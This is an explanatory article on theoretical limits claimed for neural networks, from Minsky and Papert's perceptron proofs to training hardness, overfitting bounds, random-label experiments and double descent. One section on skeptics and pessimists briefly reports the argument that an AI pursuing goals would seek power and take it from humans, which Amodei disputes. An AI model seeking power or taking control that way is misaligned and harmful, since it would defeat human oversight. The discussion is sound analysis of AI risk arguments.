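# A priori limits on neural networks claimed by skeptics, and how they fared

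## What is an a priori limit on neural networks, and how can one be scored?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote for it. Such networks now translate languages, recognise faces, hold conversations and prove theorems. Since the 1960s, critics from computer science, linguistics, psychology and philosophy have argued that neural networks could not do some of these things, or could not do them without a fundamentally different design.

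Many of these critics argued for an a priori limit, which is a claim that a kind of system cannot do something, based on theory about its design or about minds rather than on trying it at scale. Some started from the mathematics of the networks, others from an account of what grammar or thought requires. Philosophers reserve "a priori" for knowledge that doesn't depend on experience, and few of these claims meet that standard. Often the critic had just seen a small network fail at something and used theory to argue that no network of that kind could succeed.

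### How a network learns

A network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that measures its strength. The program computes a unit's activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a scheme in which input units take in information from outside, output units deliver the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units lie in between.

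Suppose a network with one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit is meant to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The input is 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a green one, and the output should be 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe. The weight from the input unit to the hidden unit starts at 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit starts at 0.8. A red tomato then gives the hidden unit an activation of 0.5 and the output unit an activation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The correct output is 1, so the result is 0.6 too low.

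Training changes the weights to shrink that error. If the second weight goes up by a tiny amount, the output rises by 0.5 times that amount, because the hidden unit passes on 0.5. If the first weight goes up by a tiny amount, the output rises by 0.8 times that amount. Backpropagation calculates these sensitivities for every weight, starting at the output and going back layer by layer. The training program then moves each weight by its sensitivity times the error times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight becomes 0.548 and the second 0.83, and the same tomato now gets about 0.455, which is a little better. The program repeats this step many thousands of times with many examples.

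Real units also transform the sum nonlinearly, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can, because multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.8 is the same as multiplying once by 0.4.

The goal of training a network is generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. An early success was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to read English text aloud. During training, its output progressed from noise to something like babbling to fairly good pronunciation, including of text outside its training set.

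A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the training in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance. At each step the model gets a passage such as "The cat is on the" and predicts the next token, and its weights are adjusted to make the token that came next more probable. After billions of such steps, it can write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters preferred.

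Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks processed words one after another, which made them slow to train and poor with long passages. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Its central mechanism, self-attention, calculates how relevant every earlier token is to each token, so that the numbers representing "it" can draw on the noun "it" refers to. The models that Millière and Buckner discuss have between ten billion and a trillion adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them on the same principle as in the tomato example. Nobody programs grammar, facts or logic into the network, and much of the disagreement between its critics and defenders is about whether it acquires them anyway.

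### Symbols or weights

Most of the critics had a rival approach in mind, symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, an early conversational program from 1971, analysed its users' sentences with a complex set of such rules. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise in networks of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections, called weights. The symbolic camp thinks knowledge consists of strings of symbols, while connectionists think it is spread across the weights, and no single weight need stand for anything. The two views do not strictly exclude each other, since some connectionists hold that the brain's network implements a symbol processor at a higher level of description.

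Symbolic methods dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s, and neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the time the subject became a standard part of computer science teaching, according to *Between the Booms*, a history in Communications of the ACM. The symbolic researchers had a serious argument, which can be illustrated with "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Only someone who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not will see that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun in the second. A machine that handles language therefore seemed to need knowledge of the world, which someone would have to write in. At IBM in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group instead estimated word-to-word probabilities from a large body of text, much of it legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. By 1984 their system could transcribe speech from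 a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe needed all night for a sentence. The system was statistical and not yet a neural network, but by about 1992 methods like it had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. The symbolic researchers were right that the sentences are ambiguous, but wrong about what a useful machine would need to handle them.

### Four kinds of limit

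A network can fail in several ways, which theorists mostly study separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts with three classical questions: which functions a network can represent efficiently, when training reaches useful weights, and why networks with very large capacity perform well beyond their training sample. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) similarly divides a network's error on new cases into representation, optimisation and generalisation error.

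Suppose, for example, that a tomato-sorting network gets 10 of 100 new photographs wrong. The best weights its design allows would still get 2 wrong, and those 2 are representation error. The weights that best fit the training photographs would get 7 of the new ones wrong, so 5 more are generalisation error. The last 3 arise because training stopped before reaching those best-fitting weights. A critic can claim a limit in any of these three places, or in a fourth that the sum leaves out.

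One kind of critic claims that no setting of the network's weights, however it was found, would do the task. This is a claim about expressivity, meaning what a network could compute with the best possible weights. Claims of this kind are the most open to proof, and the famous proofs are those of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969 about perceptrons, networks with one trainable layer. Such a theorem remains true, but it covers only the design it assumes, and an extra layer may put a network outside it.

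A critic may instead grant that good weights exist but deny that training will find them. This is a claim about learnability, which depends on the training method, the data and the computing power as well as the network's design. Proofs are therefore harder to apply in practice, but one successful training run is enough to refute a flat claim that training cannot find such weights.

A third complaint is that a network will fit its examples and then fail on new ones. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs and did fairly well on others, but Pinker and Prince pointed out in 1988 that it did badly on some unfamiliar regular verbs. They took this as a sign that networks have a fundamental difficulty with general rules. Testing such a claim requires cases the network has not seen. These are much harder to find for a language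 model trained on a good part of the internet than for a network trained on 460 verbs, because the model's training text may include the test questions and their answers. A perfect score on the training data is weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule, since large networks can memorise labels that researchers assigned at random.

The last claim is that the network cannot understand, even if it answers every question correctly. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, whose makers had stored a good reply to anything a questioner might say. It would converse like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it would have no intelligence at all. Correct behaviour therefore does not settle whether a network understands, and judging the claim also requires evidence about what goes on inside the network.

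Millière and Buckner accept that much, but they object to what they call the Redescription Fallacy, the inference that a language model cannot have some mental capacity because it merely predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is merely hammers striking strings. The argument needs a further premise, that nothing fitting the description could carry out the process in question, and critics seldom supply it. Millière and Buckner conclude that many disputes about networks cannot be settled a priori from the general features of an untrained model. Their conclusion looks sound for claims about training, generalisation and understanding, but a theorem about what a design can represent needs no experiment.

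### Scoring a claim

It may seem unfair to treat a philosophical argument as a forecast and mark it right or wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, defend the practice. The law of conservation of energy, they note, is a prediction about every perpetual-motion machine that anyone will ever build, and an impossibility claim about AI rules out some futures in the same way. Their method is to find the most reasonable version of the claim that observation could prove false, without shrinking an argument one likes or inflating one that one dislikes, and then to bring its unstated assumptions into the open. For a priori limits on networks, that comes to four questions:

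1. Was the claim true as stated?
2. What wider conclusion did its author, or its readers, draw from it?
3. What can systems do in 2026?
4. What would the author count as refutation?

A claim can pass on the first question and fail badly on the second. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This result hardly constrains the future, because it leaves room for an algorithm that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though it seems at first to rule out AI altogether.

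Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem of unstated assumptions with a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas started from Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas thought people can see that the corresponding sentence for themselves is true, and concluded that no machine can be a mind. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that a real program on a real computer behaves like an idealised formal system that instantly knows everything it could prove, rather than like a fallible person. It also puts no limit on what a machine could do. Armstrong and colleagues take its testable part to be the much milder prediction that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference.

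Any answer to the question about present systems needs a date, because a list of failures becomes outdated within months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Great ability in one area has not meant reliability in another. In February of the same year, the International AI Safety Report still found general-purpose models failing at tasks as simple as counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report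 2026*.

Some authors ruled out only a particular design, so the success of a different design does not prove them wrong, though it may disappoint readers who took them to mean all networks. Others would not accept any performance as evidence of understanding, so even a network that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not refute them. But they also cannot cite a model's blunders as confirmation, because they have already declared its behaviour irrelevant.

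### Skeptics and pessimists

All these critics are capability skeptics, meaning they argue that neural networks cannot reach some ability, or cannot reach it without a different design. An AI risk pessimist thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, which usually requires the kind of highly capable machines that the skeptic doubts. News coverage tends to describe both as opponents of AI. A person can hold both views if they expect little from today's networks but think whatever replaces them is likely to cause a catastrophe.

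The skeptics' record matters to the dispute about AI risk because much of the pessimists' case is also theoretical. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, summarizes a common version of that case. Gaining power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to pursue many goals in many settings will learn to seek power, and will end by taking it from humans. Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague argument full of hidden assumptions for a proof, and that over a decade of work with AI systems has made him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". He still considers misaligned AI a real danger, because the systems are unpredictable and hard to control. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, offer no theory that data could prove false. Anyone inclined to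 agree can cite the skeptics as a warning, since the skeptics also argued from first principles about neural networks, and networks went on to do several of the things they had ruled out. How much that warning applies to the pessimists depends on who made the failed predictions, and on whether the pessimists' arguments share the faults that made those predictions fail.

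## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons in 1969?

Minsky and Papert published their proofs in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The theorems are correct, and they concern a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had presented to the public in 1958. The book also contains a short guess about larger networks. Many readers mistook it for a theorem, but it turned out to be wrong.

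### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt's team built its first perceptron, the Mark I, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a machine with a retina of 20 by 20 light-sensitive points. The retina fed 512 association units, each of which took input from at most 40 of the 400 points, and the association units fed 8 output units.

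An association unit is a feature detector that is on only when the points it covers show a certain pattern. Its connections to the retina never change. An output unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only these weights, so researchers now call the machine a one-layer network.

The learning rule is simple. If an output unit stays off when it should have fired, the weight of every feature that was on goes up by one. If it fires when it should have stayed off, those weights go down by one. After a correct answer nothing changes. (The threshold can learn too, if it counts as the weight of one extra feature that is always on.)

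Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights sorts all the training images correctly, this rule finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff tightened the result in 1962, according to the web history *The Perceptron*. The usual proof scales the list of correct weights, called the solution, to length 1 and assumes that it gets every image right by a margin of at least γ. The overlap between the current weights and the solution is the sum of the products of matching weights. Each correction increases this overlap by at least γ, so after *k* corrections it is at least *k*γ. A correction happens only after a wrong answer, so it never pushes along the direction in which the weights already point. Each correction therefore adds at most *R*² to their squared length, where *R* is the length of the longest list of features, and after *k* corrections their length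 is at most *R*√*k*. Because the solution has length 1, the overlap cannot exceed the length of the current weights. So *k*γ ≤ *R*√*k*, and there can be no more than *R*²/γ² corrections.

Minsky later told an interviewer that he had not believed the theorem at first. Once he accepted it, he began to worry about its assumption that a solution exists.

The newspapers said little about that condition. At a press event in Washington in 1958, Rosenblatt showed a perceptron, simulated on an IBM 704 computer, that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do all of this, though not with one layer. Rosenblatt knew his machine was far from doing any of it. The perceptron compared images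 by the number of retina points they shared, so by that measure two squares in different places had nothing in common. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to separate a figure from its background and how to train any connections before the last layer.

### Exclusive-or

The most famous case where no solution exists is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* computes it directly from the two inputs.

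- With both inputs at 0 the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1 the unit must fire, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second at 1 it must fire too, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both at 1 it must stay off, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, and the fourth condition fails. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

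Adding one hidden unit lets the network compute XOR. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2, and it has a threshold of 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
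| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was known before 1969. Olazaran points to a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to explain the limits of one-layer networks and recommended adding layers. The example is also less of a problem for Rosenblatt's machine than the popular story suggests, because the hidden unit in the table, with its fixed weights and input from two points, is the sort of association unit that the Mark I already had by the hundred. A perceptron is unable to compute exclusive-or only if each of its features covers a single point. For a more general result, Minsky and Papert needed to know how large the features must be.

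### How much must a feature cover?

Minsky and Papert measure a task by its order, the smallest number *k* for which a perceptron can do the task with features that each cover at most *k* points. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* explain that the number of points per feature is the only thing restricted. A feature may respond to its points by any rule, there may be any number of features, and the weights may take any values. Without the restriction there would be nothing to prove, since a single feature covering the whole image could compute the answer.

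Exclusive-or has order 2. It is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an image has an odd or even number of dark points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its features depends on every point in the image.

To see why, suppose that no feature covers every point. For any one feature, we can choose a point it misses and pair each possible image with the one that differs from it only at that point. The feature gives the same answer for both images in a pair, but one has an odd number of dark points and the other an even number. The feature's answers therefore add up to the same total over all odd images as over all even images. This is true of every feature, so it is also true of their weighted sum. But a perceptron that recognised odd images would give each of them a weighted sum above the threshold and each even image a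 sum no higher than the threshold. Since there are equally many odd and even images, the odd total would have to be larger, which is a contradiction. The Mark I's features each covered 40 points out of 400, so it could never have learned parity on its full retina.

The other well-known task is connectedness, telling whether the dark points form a single piece. Suppose first that each feature covers only a small patch of the image. The image contains three long parallel lines, one above another, and at each end a short stroke joins the middle line to the line above or below it. If both strokes go up, the top two lines form a closed loop and the bottom line is separate. If one stroke goes up and the other down, the three lines form a single S-shaped curve. If both go down, there are two pieces again.

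With both strokes up, the drawing is in two pieces, so the perceptron's sum must not exceed the threshold. Moving either stroke down alone connects the drawing, so it must raise the sum above the threshold. No patch covers both ends, so when both strokes move down, the sum rises by both amounts and ends up higher than after either move alone. The perceptron therefore calls the drawing connected, although it is again in two pieces. Minsky and Papert used four drawings of this kind, and their argument is the same as the one for exclusive-or, with the ends of the drawing as the two inputs. Teachers often use a simpler picture, a winding line with and without a gap, but it does not prove the limit, because a perceptron can count loose ends with very small features, as the web note *Hiding Figures* points out.

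A harder theorem allows a feature's points to lie anywhere in the image and limits only their number. Suppose every second row of an image is dark, with *m* gaps between the dark rows, and some points in the gaps are dark too. The figure is connected exactly when every gap contains a dark point. Where the points lie within a gap doesn't matter, so the perceptron's sum must still give the right answer when averaged over every arrangement of the points within their gaps. If each feature covers at most *k* points, this average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the numbers of dark points in the gaps. Minsky and Papert then considered a series of 2*m* + 1 images in which the number of dark points in each gap follows a quadratic curve, chosen so that every second image has exactly one empty gap and the others have none. Along the series, the average becomes a polynomial of degree at most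 2*k*, and it has to drop to the threshold and climb back above it *m* times. That requires a degree of at least 2*m*, so *k* must be at least *m*, and features must cover more points as the image grows. For an image of 100 by 100 points, the book puts the requirement at many hundreds of points per feature.

An ordinary computer program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It can start at one dark point, mark that point's dark neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, and finally check whether any dark point remains unmarked. Minsky and Papert stressed that this takes very little memory, which made the perceptron look worse. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's own cover showed two spiral patterns, one connected and one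 not, that readers could hardly tell apart. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted a general learning machine.

### A guess about many layers

The theorems all assume a single layer of trainable weights. The people building these machines cared most about what would happen with more layers, and Minsky and Papert gave that question a few sentences near the end of the book. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to networks with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks, or a deep reason why none could exist.

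Nothing in the book's mathematics supports the guess. The parity proof fails once features can feed into other features, and the table above shows that a hidden unit removes the simplest limit. But Minsky and Papert had seen a decade pass without anyone finding a good way to train a second layer.

Block objected to this. He wrote that Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron first because they could prove things about it, and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Bernard Widrow, who had led a rival network project at Stanford University, told Olazaran that the book had defined perceptrons so narrowly that its results hardly applied to the machines his group was working on. But neither man could cite a multilayer network that learned reliably.

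### Did the book kill neural networks?

Readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were hopeless, and the usual story is that this ended research on them for more than a decade. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) agrees that people read the book this way, but says that it really showed "something much less than this". He blames a habit in AI of judging each kind of mechanism as good or bad for everything, whereas he and Minsky had asked what perceptrons were good for. By his count, more than half of the book concerns surprising things that perceptrons can do.

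Papert also admits that he felt some hostility and wanted to stop money and effort from going into applications he still considered misguided. Minsky had been blunter in a 1981 profile, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

The dates are evidence against his view. Olazaran interviewed members of the main American groups and found that two of the three had left the field well before the book came out. Widrow's group turned to adaptive filters and antennas around 1965. Its one-layer learning rule worked very well there and was later used in telephone modems. On networks with several trainable layers, Widrow recalled, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group at Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty while its funding was running out, and by 1966 it had switched to symbolic AI and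 a mobile robot called Shakey. Only Rosenblatt continued, but an official of the Office of Naval Research remembered that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

But Minsky's influence began before the book. He had debated with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and in a 1961 paper he wrote that perceptrons could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. He also advised the group at Stanford Research Institute a couple of times, and it hired one of his former students to teach it symbolic programming. Olazaran calls the book the last push in a controversy that was nearly over, and attributes the outcome more to allies, money and rhetoric than to evidence. His interviews also suggest a simpler cause. Everyone knew that the next step was to train a second layer, and several capable groups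 tried, but none succeeded.

The book probably did more harm later, by discouraging people who might have tried again. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks through the 1970s, complained that it had a dampening effect on everyone doing that work. Paul Werbos developed a method much like backpropagation in that decade and met resistance to the idea of applying it to neural networks.

### Backpropagation and the second edition

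In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the method the earlier groups had been looking for. The old units were either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight in an early layer usually didn't change the output or show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose activation rises smoothly, so every weight has some measurable effect on the error, as backpropagation requires.

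One of the connectionists' demonstrations was a network that learned exclusive-or. Papert was unimpressed because the network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn the correct answers for four inputs, about 558 for each. He attributed this slowness to learning two things in the same set of weights, since recognizing one-zero and recognizing zero-one are each much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that combining two tasks in a perceptron can, in some cases, multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Connectionists assumed that their new networks were free of this problem, but Papert thought they should assume the networks had it until they had shown otherwise.

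He and Minsky made a broader argument in a new chapter for the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. As Papert summarized it, the revival rested on "toy-sized problems", with no theory showing that the networks would still perform at a realistic size. He wrote that the connectionists had failed to read the 1969 book as a warning that networks "scale very badly". He also denied that faster computers explained the revival, arguing that the influential demonstrations could easily have run on 1970 computers.

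If he was right about the computers, the last point weakens his own side's case. It would mean that when Minsky and Papert judged the extension to many layers sterile, the hardware for a successful demonstration was about to arrive or already there, and only the training method was missing. A decade of failed attempts was evidence about the methods people had tried, though it had looked like evidence about multilayer networks themselves.

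In 1988, Papert reasonably complained that no theory showed large neural networks would work, but he was wrong to predict that they would scale poorly. The theorems showing that difficulty grows with problem size applied only to perceptrons with one trainable layer, and he extended them to deeper networks by analogy. Backpropagation now trains language models to do tasks that nobody in 1988 would have called toy problems. Connectionists at the time had no proof for their optimism either, and some worried that backpropagation might settle on weights that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

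The theorems on exclusive-or, parity and connectedness still hold, but only for the machines they describe. Part of the passage containing the bad guess also holds up. Minsky and Papert doubted that the perceptron's learning theorem would extend to networks with many layers, and backpropagation came with no such guarantee. Rumelhart and his colleagues could report only that it had worked in their tests. But Minsky and Papert were wrong about how much the guarantee mattered, because a method that usually finds good weights turned out to be enough, even though nobody could prove in advance that it would find them.

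Papert's advice to ask which tasks suit which mechanism has also held up better than his forecast. Theorists still use parity as a test case, including for transformers, which have a different kind of trouble with it. Papert wrote that working on the book taught him to respect "the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" what a computational system can or cannot do. Some of his and Minsky's hunches about the simple perceptron took them years to prove and others turned out to be seriously flawed, but they neither proved nor disproved their hunch about many layers.

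## Why were large networks expected to be untrainable or to overfit?

In 1988 Minsky and Papert had no proof that networks with many layers scale badly, but learning theorists had results that seemed to support this. Some suggested that no program could find good weights for a large network in a reasonable time. Others suggested that a network with more weights than examples would memorise the examples and fail on new cases. The theorems are still true, yet large networks train without much trouble and generalise well.

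### A three-node network

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied one of the smallest networks with a hidden layer. It has any number of binary inputs and three on-or-off units like the perceptron's, two hidden and one output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example in a given list correctly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

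The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into training examples. The puzzle is to divide some people into two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Each person gets one input. The network should fire when all inputs are off, stay off when exactly one person's input is on, and fire when the inputs of a whole listed group are on. A few extra inputs and examples force the output unit to fire only when both hidden units do. Each person's input alone must then switch off at least one hidden unit, and the person joins that unit's team. If a listed group were all on one team, each member's input alone would switch off the same unit, so their inputs together would also switch it off, and the network would fail to fire for that group. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a solution to the puzzle, and a solution likewise gives weights that fit.

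Abrahamsen and colleagues later proved, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that the general training problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

Blum and Rivest thought their theorem supported the view that training is intrinsically difficult, but they claimed only that any training method will be slow on some sets of examples, and they noted that a different network might learn the same examples easily. For example, training their three-node network can again be NP-complete when the output unit computes exclusive-or. But a larger machine, a perceptron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs, can fit any examples that this network can fit, and a standard method finds its weights quickly.

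### Getting stuck

Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training a network, can stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. No theorem showed that this would happen in practice, but Goodfellow and Saxe (2015) recall in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* that fear of it led researchers to invent elaborate ways of preparing a network before training. They add that modern networks reach negligible training error on complex tasks with plain gradient descent.

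The fear that training would get stuck in poor local minima came partly from picturing the error as a landscape in two or three dimensions. At a local minimum the error has to curve upward in every direction, and a network has as many directions as weights. If each direction were a coin toss, only about one flat point in a million would be a minimum with 20 weights, and practically none would be with a million weights. The directions are not independent, but Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used results about random functions to reach a similar conclusion in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They argued that flat points with high error are nearly always saddle points, where the error still falls in some direction, and that local minima tend to be almost as good as the best solution. They found the same pattern in small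 networks trained on images. Saddle points often lie on wide plateaus where learning is very slow, so researchers could easily mistake one for a local minimum.

Proofs cover only part of this. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is a global one in deep networks without nonlinear units, but such networks can compute no more than a single layer can. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives datasets that produce bad local minima in ordinary networks, though large networks seldom get stuck in them on the data people care about.

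### More weights than examples

Suppose a network has to estimate the weight of a 100-gram tomato from a photograph. We train a small network twice, on different sets of photographs, and it estimates 89 and 91 grams. A large network trained on the same two sets estimates 85 and 115. The small network's average estimate is 10 grams off, so its squared bias is 100. Its estimates each differ from their average by 1 gram, so its variance is 1. The large network has no bias, but its variance is 15², or 225. Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance, and any noise in the data that no network could predict. Leaving out the noise, it is 101 for the small network and 225 for the large one.

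Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) argued in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* that the trade-off between bias and variance severely limits neural networks. A flexible network can learn anything from unlimited data, but they wrote that a large enough training set for a task like reading any handwritten character under any conditions "exists only in theory". They argued that faster hardware would not make up for the shortage of examples. They concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult perception problems, and that learning complex tasks was essentially impossible unless people built carefully chosen biases into the machine.

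Geman and colleagues' own data were less clear. They trained networks with up to 24 hidden units on 200 handwritten digits at a time, after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random. Bias fell and variance rose as the networks grew, except that variance dipped in the largest ones. They attributed the dip to complications in training. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) revisited this anomaly in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measuring bias and variance in much wider networks. Both fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training examples. The results for deeper networks were less clear-cut.

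### A bound that guarantees nothing

Statistical learning theory has a more formal version of the worry about overfitting. The VC dimension of a network, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the network can label in every possible way as its weights are varied. A perceptron that receives two numbers directly has VC dimension 3. It can label three points in all eight possible ways if they don't lie on a line, but it can't label any four points in all sixteen ways. For example, it can't produce the exclusive-or labelling of the corners of a square. If a network could have fitted any labels for its training examples, the fact that it fitted the actual ones is little evidence that it will label new examples correctly.

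With constants and smaller terms left out, a typical bound for yes-or-no tasks is

error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of examples. A perceptron with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11. With 50,000 examples the last term is √(11/50,000), or about 0.015, so the perceptron should do at most 1.5 percentage points worse on new cases than in training.

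According to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the VC dimension of a deep network often matches or exceeds its number of weights. If the two are equal for an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, the last term of the bound is √33, or about 5.7. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 574%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the term to ten percentage points would take about 165 million images. Neal and colleagues quote Vapnik's 1999 advice to avoid overfitting by building networks with a small VC dimension.

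### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same design again with the same settings. A picture of a cat might now be labeled a truck, so the classifier could learn the labels only by memorizing them.

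| Network | Weights | New images correct, true labels | Training images correct, random labels | New images correct, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

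This undermines the most natural defence of the theory, that large networks are simpler than their number of weights suggests. A bound based only on what the network can represent is the same for true and random labels. It has to allow for the 90% error after training on random labels, so it cannot explain the 14% error after training on true ones. The usual precautions against overfitting did not account for the difference either. All the figures in the table come from training without them, and adding them raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images only from about 86% to 89%.

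The table also partly supports Geman and colleagues. The plain network has slightly more weights than the Inception network and fits its training images just as well, but it gets far fewer new images right. Inception applies the same small feature detectors all over the image, which is the kind of bias they recommended. They were right that such a bias helps, but the plain network, which has none of it, was still right about new images five times as often as chance.

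### Double descent

A standard textbook warned that a model with no training error is overfit and will typically generalise poorly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed where this stops being true. In their main model, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron, only the last layer was trained. They fitted it to 10,000 handwritten digits and kept adding features.

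As the number of features grew, the error on new digits at first followed the textbook curve, falling and then rising as the model began to overfit. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training digit exactly. At that point the model was useless for telling new digits apart. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier low point. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent. They found a similar one in networks trained by backpropagation and in random forests, which are not neural networks.

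At the peak there is essentially one way to fit the data, and it requires an irregular function. Past the peak there are many ways, and the training method in this experiment found the one with the smallest weights. Suppose a model has to output 4 for an example whose features all equal 1. With one feature, the weight must be 4, and its square is 16. With four features, each weight can be 1, and the squares add up to only 4. Smaller weights usually give a smoother function, which is less likely to swing sharply between the training examples.

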